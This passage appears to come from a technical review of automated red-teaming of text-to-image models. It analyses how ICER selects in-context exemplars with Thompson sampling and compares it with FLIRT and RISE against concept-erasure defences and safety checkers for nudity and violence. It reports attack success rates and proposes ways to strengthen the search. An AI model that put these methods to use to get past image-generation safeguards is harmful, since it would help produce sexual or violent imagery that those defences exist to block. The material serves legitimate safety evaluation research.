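*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) explains the method with three options. The first has succeeded 600 times in 1,000 tries, the second 400 times in 1,000, and the third twice in five. A greedy rule would choose the first option almost forever and never learn whether the third is better. The ε-greedy rule chooses at random in a small share ε of turns, so it tests the second option as often as the third, even though the second is almost certainly not the best. Thompson sampling chooses each option with the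 probability that it is the best, given the results so far. In this example, it chooses the first option 82% of the time, the third 18% and the second practically never.

The method keeps two numbers for each option, α for successes and β for failures, both starting at 1. They define a Beta distribution, which describes how likely each possible success rate is. Its average is α / (α + β), and it becomes narrower as results accumulate. At each turn, the program draws a random value from every distribution and chooses the option with the highest value. ICER does the same for every entry i in its memory but takes the top three:

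π_i ~ Beta(α_i, β_i); show the three entries with the highest π_i

In the following invented example, the memory holds six entries. Entry E has just joined, and we assume that new entries start at α = β = 1, as the seeds do.

| Entry | α | β | Average | Value drawn this turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 0.67 | **0.61** |
| C | 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| D | 12 | 6 | 0.67 | **0.70** |
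| E | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | **0.83** |
| F | 3 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

The red LM receives B, D and E. A greedy rule would have chosen F instead of E, because F has the higher average. E's distribution is flat, so its value could have fallen anywhere between 0 and 1. Starting with a flat distribution gives new entries a good chance of an early trial.

The program then updates the records of all three exemplars in the same way. Let s be the similarity between the new picture and the one from the original request, and let u be the new picture's score for unsafe content. The last two columns show the resulting averages for D and E.

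| Result | Change | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture too different (s = 0.55, below the limit of 0.7) | β + (1 − s) | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Similar picture, not unsafe enough (u = 0.3) | α + u, β + (1 − u) | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Success | α + 1 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

One result changes E's average far more than D's, because D already has a long record. Chin and colleagues used partial credit instead of recording only success or failure because they worried that all-or-nothing records would become lopsided and make the search settle too early on a poor set of exemplars.

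The main text sets the threshold for giving an exemplar full credit at 0.8, the success level, but the appendix sets it at 0.6, the level for joining the memory. A picture that scores 0.7 would add 0.7 to α and 0.3 to β under the main text's rule, but 1 to α and nothing to β under the appendix's. Anyone reimplementing the method would need to check the code.

### The gain from memory

On ESD, ICER succeeded on 48.71% of the nudity requests, while the same red LM with three fixed exemplars succeeded on 15.24%. Most of this difference may come from unequal budgets. ICER's 48.71% comes from 2,000 iterations, an average of 4.3 for each of the 466 requests. The 15.24% also appears in the test of starting exemplars, which went through the requests only once and in which ICER reached 24.25%.

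Extra visits can help a lot even without a memory. If fixed exemplars succeeded on 15.24% of the remaining requests at every visit, 4.3 visits would bring the total to about 51%. The real total would be lower, because the remaining requests are the harder ones. ICER slowed down for this reason too, and finished below the roughly 70% that a steady 24.25% per visit would have given it. If fixed exemplars slowed down as much, they would reach roughly 33%. This estimate is crude, and running fixed exemplars for all 2,000 iterations would give a much better one.

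In the fairer single-pass comparison, ICER has an advantage of 3.2 to 9.0 percentage points across six defended models, with the largest on ESD. A second rewriting instruction gave gains of 1.9 to 8.4 points, so the benefit does not depend on one wording of the task. For violence, the figures on four models imply gains of 5.1 to 15.7 points, if the fixed-exemplar results there also come from a single pass. The effects of the memory and Thompson sampling cannot be separated in any of these gains, because Chin and colleagues did not publish a single-pass result for random choice from the memory.

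The memory also takes time to become useful. On nudity, fixed exemplars were ahead for about the first 140 iterations, probably because they were written for the purpose, while ICER's three starting pairs contain no successful attacks.

The choice of red LM mattered about as much as the memory. When Chin and colleagues replaced Zephyr-7B with Llama-3.1-8B, ICER's single-pass success rate on ESD fell from 24.25% to 14.81%, slightly below Zephyr's result with fixed exemplars. They attribute such differences to a trade-off between following instructions well and having strong safety training.

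### The gain from selection

Chin and colleagues also compared three ways of choosing exemplars from the same growing memory. The table shows the percentage of requests that succeeded. Receler, SAFREE and RECE are further methods of suppressing unwanted concepts. The results for random choice and Thompson sampling are averages over three runs, and those for ε-greedy come from one run.

| Defence | Nudity: random | ε-greedy | Thompson | Violence: random | ε-greedy | Thompson |
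|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 43.35 | 44.42 | 48.71 | 54.01 | 53.70 | 61.73 |
| Max | 51.71 | 51.29 | 57.37 | 38.43 | 39.35 | 44.91 |
| Receler | 33.26 | 29.83 | 36.27 | 37.04 | 32.87 | 42.75 |
| AdvUnlearn | 15.88 | 12.45 | 17.60 | 15.43 | 16.67 | 23.30 |
| SAFREE | 34.77 | 28.33 | 39.92 | 39.35 | 38.43 | 47.45 |
| RECE | 25.75 | 20.60 | 29.62 | 55.55 | 56.48 | 58.11 |

Thompson sampling beat random choice in all 12 comparisons, by 1.7 to 8.1 points. The gap was larger than either method's standard deviation in every case except nudity on AdvUnlearn. Choosing exemplars by Thompson sampling therefore seems to help, but only modestly. On ESD, Thompson sampling raised successful nudity requests from 202 to 227.

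The ε-greedy rule beat random choice in only four of the 12 comparisons. Favouring the best records is apparently not enough if a rule relies too heavily on early results. Russo and colleagues show how this can happen with three options that succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. If a greedy rule tries the 70% option first and it succeeds twice, the rule will probably keep choosing it, because the untested options still have an estimated success rate of only 50%.

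Sarukkai and colleagues found a similar division on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based environment. Storing every successful attempt raised their agent's success rate from 73% to 89%, and selecting the best examples as well raised it to 93%. They chose examples partly by similarity to the current task, which ICER does not do. It is unclear whether this would help ICER, since on ESD the average similarity between a request and the original requests in its exemplars was 0.375 for successful rewrites and 0.374 for unsuccessful ones.

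### ICER compared with FLIRT

Chin and colleagues ran FLIRT's Scoring rule on the same requests, and ICER had a higher success rate on all six defended models for both violence and nudity. The next table gives some of these results and several other tests.

| Test | FLIRT (Scoring) | ICER |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity, ESD | 34.55% | 48.71% |
| Nudity, Max | 42.06% | 57.37% |
| Nudity, AdvUnlearn | 6.22% | 17.60% |
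| Nudity, ESD, run until no new successes | 47.85% | 60.94% |
| Nudity, AdvUnlearn, run until no new successes | 14.81% | 27.25% |
| Nudity, FLUX without a defence | 82% | 96% |
| Nudity, FLUX with ESD | 44% | 82% |
| Violence, ESD | 38.89% | 61.73% |
| Violence, RECE | 6.02% | 58.11% |

The longer runs continued until 300 iterations in a row produced no new success. On ESD, FLIRT eventually reached 47.85%, nearly the same as ICER's standard run of 2,000 iterations. ICER also improved with more time and finished 13 points ahead of FLIRT.

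For nudity, the gap was largest on FLUX with ESD, where ICER's success rate was 38 points higher. The FLUX tests used only 100 requests and 500 steps, so they are not directly comparable with the main results, but they suggest that ICER's advantage extends beyond Stable Diffusion v1-4, the model used for all six main defences.

ICER's lead over FLIRT was much smaller when Stable Diffusion's safety checker blocked unsafe pictures. ICER succeeded on 73.2% of requests and FLIRT on 69.2%. Chin and colleagues explain that ICER gets no score to learn from when a picture is blocked. This would be a serious limitation on commercial services, which often return an error instead of a picture.

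The exemplar memory adds almost no running time or graphics memory use. Chin and colleagues measured 6 to 8 minutes per request and 20.5 GB of graphics memory for both methods.

### Reasons for caution about the comparison

The comparison comes from the ICER paper, which ran FLIRT with ICER's red LM instead of the original GPT-Neo. This is reasonable for comparing the algorithms, but the results do not show how the original FLIRT would have performed.

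The bigger change was that Chin and colleagues required FLIRT's pictures, like ICER's, to resemble the one from a particular request, which FLIRT was not designed to do. Success depends strongly on how strict this requirement is. In one test on ESD, ICER succeeded on 67.38% of requests with a similarity limit of 0.5, 49.79% with 0.7, and 1.93% with 0.9. ICER also led all the baselines at limits of 0.3 and 0.5, so the strict limit alone probably does not explain its advantage.

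Scoring may also have been the wrong FLIRT rule for this test, which counts each request only once. Scoring-LIFO might have suited it better because it repeats itself less often.

On RECE, FLIRT succeeded on only 6.02% of the violence requests, while fixed exemplars with an ordinary rewriting instruction succeeded on 35.15%. A gap this large suggests a problem with how FLIRT was adapted or run, though a feedback loop could also settle on poor exemplars. ICER's 52-point lead over FLIRT on these requests is therefore weak evidence that a growing memory helps.

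A fairer test would keep the red LM, requests and budget the same and change only where the exemplars come from. The comparison of random choice with Thompson sampling comes close, but it does not include a four-slot list.

### Weaknesses in the exemplar records

Agrawal and Goyal (2011), in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*, proved that Thompson sampling's expected losses, compared with always choosing the best option, grow only in proportion to ln T over T turns. This growth is slow in a long run: doubling the turns from 1,000 to 2,000 raises ln T only from 6.9 to 7.6. But the proof assumes a fixed set of options, one choice per turn, and success rates that never change, and ICER meets none of these conditions.

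ICER shows three exemplars at once and gives them equal credit. If B provides a useful pattern and D and E contribute nothing, a success still adds 1 to α for all three. The error should average out as D and E appear with other exemplars, but that takes many trials. If a run draws 2,000 sets of three from a memory that ends up with 300 entries, each entry appears about 20 times on average. That may be too few to distinguish a good exemplar from a mediocre one, and could explain why selection adds only a few points.

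One alternative is to rate whole sets of exemplars. A memory with 200 entries has more than 1.3 million possible sets of three, so a program cannot test them all. *Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning* (Purohit, V and colleagues, 2025) estimates each set's score with a linear formula and tests only a shortlist of promising sets. This method needed 87% fewer calls to the language model than existing methods without losing performance, though the paper did not apply it to red teaming.

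Success rates also change during a run, because ICER removes each request once a rewrite succeeds. By the time a late exemplar joins the memory, only the hard requests remain, so it will have a worse record than an equally good exemplar that was also used on easy ones. Thompson sampling will therefore favour the older exemplar. Giving less weight to old results would reduce this bias.

Popular exemplars could also crowd out the rest, as copies of one prompt can fill FLIRT's list. *When to Forget* (2026) tested this in a simulation that chose stored memories by their success records. Selection did not narrow to a few memories, even without forced exploration, because popular memories also had more chances to fail and lose their high ratings. But the simulated success rates never changed, so the result may not apply to ICER. In ICER's runs, the average similarity between new prompts and the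 memory changed by less than 0.01 between 500 and 2,000 iterations on three of four defended models, and rose only from 0.393 to 0.410 on the fourth, Receler.

The records also depend on the image classifier. On four commercial generators, *RISE* found that NudeNet detected only 5% to 24% of the pictures that people had labelled as clear nudity violations. If ICER used NudeNet on these services, the exemplars behind most real successes would receive little credit, and the successes themselves might not enter the memory.

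*RISE* keeps a growing archive of general instructions for writing prompts instead of individual prompts. It rates instructions by their best few results rather than by their average, because most attempts on well-defended services fail and the average mainly reflects how often an instruction avoids obvious filtering. In a small test, rating by the average lowered the success rate from 2.87% to 0.92%. ICER's records are averages, so they may be less useful against well-defended services.

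After this search, *RISE* freezes its five best instructions and divides the remaining tests among them with UCB1, another bandit rule. UCB1 adds to each option's average a bonus that shrinks as the option gets more trials, then chooses the option with the highest total. The bandit assumptions fit better here because the set is fixed and each test uses one instruction. On DALL·E 3, the human-confirmed success rate rose from 5.16% during the search to 13.33% in this stage. Much of the rise probably came from using only the five best instructions, so it is weak evidence of how well UCB1 works.

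### FIFO and LIFO remain untested against a memory

No study appears to have compared FIFO, LIFO or Scoring-LIFO with a growing memory. Chin and colleagues tested only Scoring, and *RISE* cites both FLIRT and ICER but tests neither. It is therefore unknown whether ICER's advantage would hold against the FLIRT rules that produce less repetition.

Many reinforcement learning methods offer an indirect comparison because they train on a buffer of past experience. When the buffer is full, they usually discard the oldest item first (FIFO). *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports preliminary experiments in which discarding items by estimated value or novelty did no better than FIFO. However, those buffers hold far more than four items, and they supply training data rather than examples to imitate.

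According to *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning* (2018), small FIFO buffers can fill up with similar experiences once a system starts succeeding consistently, much as FLIRT's FIFO list can fill up with one type of content. The paper's method combines a small FIFO buffer for recent experience with a selective long-term memory. A prompt search could do the same by reserving one exemplar slot for the latest success and filling the others from memory. The red LM could then build on that success without waiting for Thompson sampling to select it.
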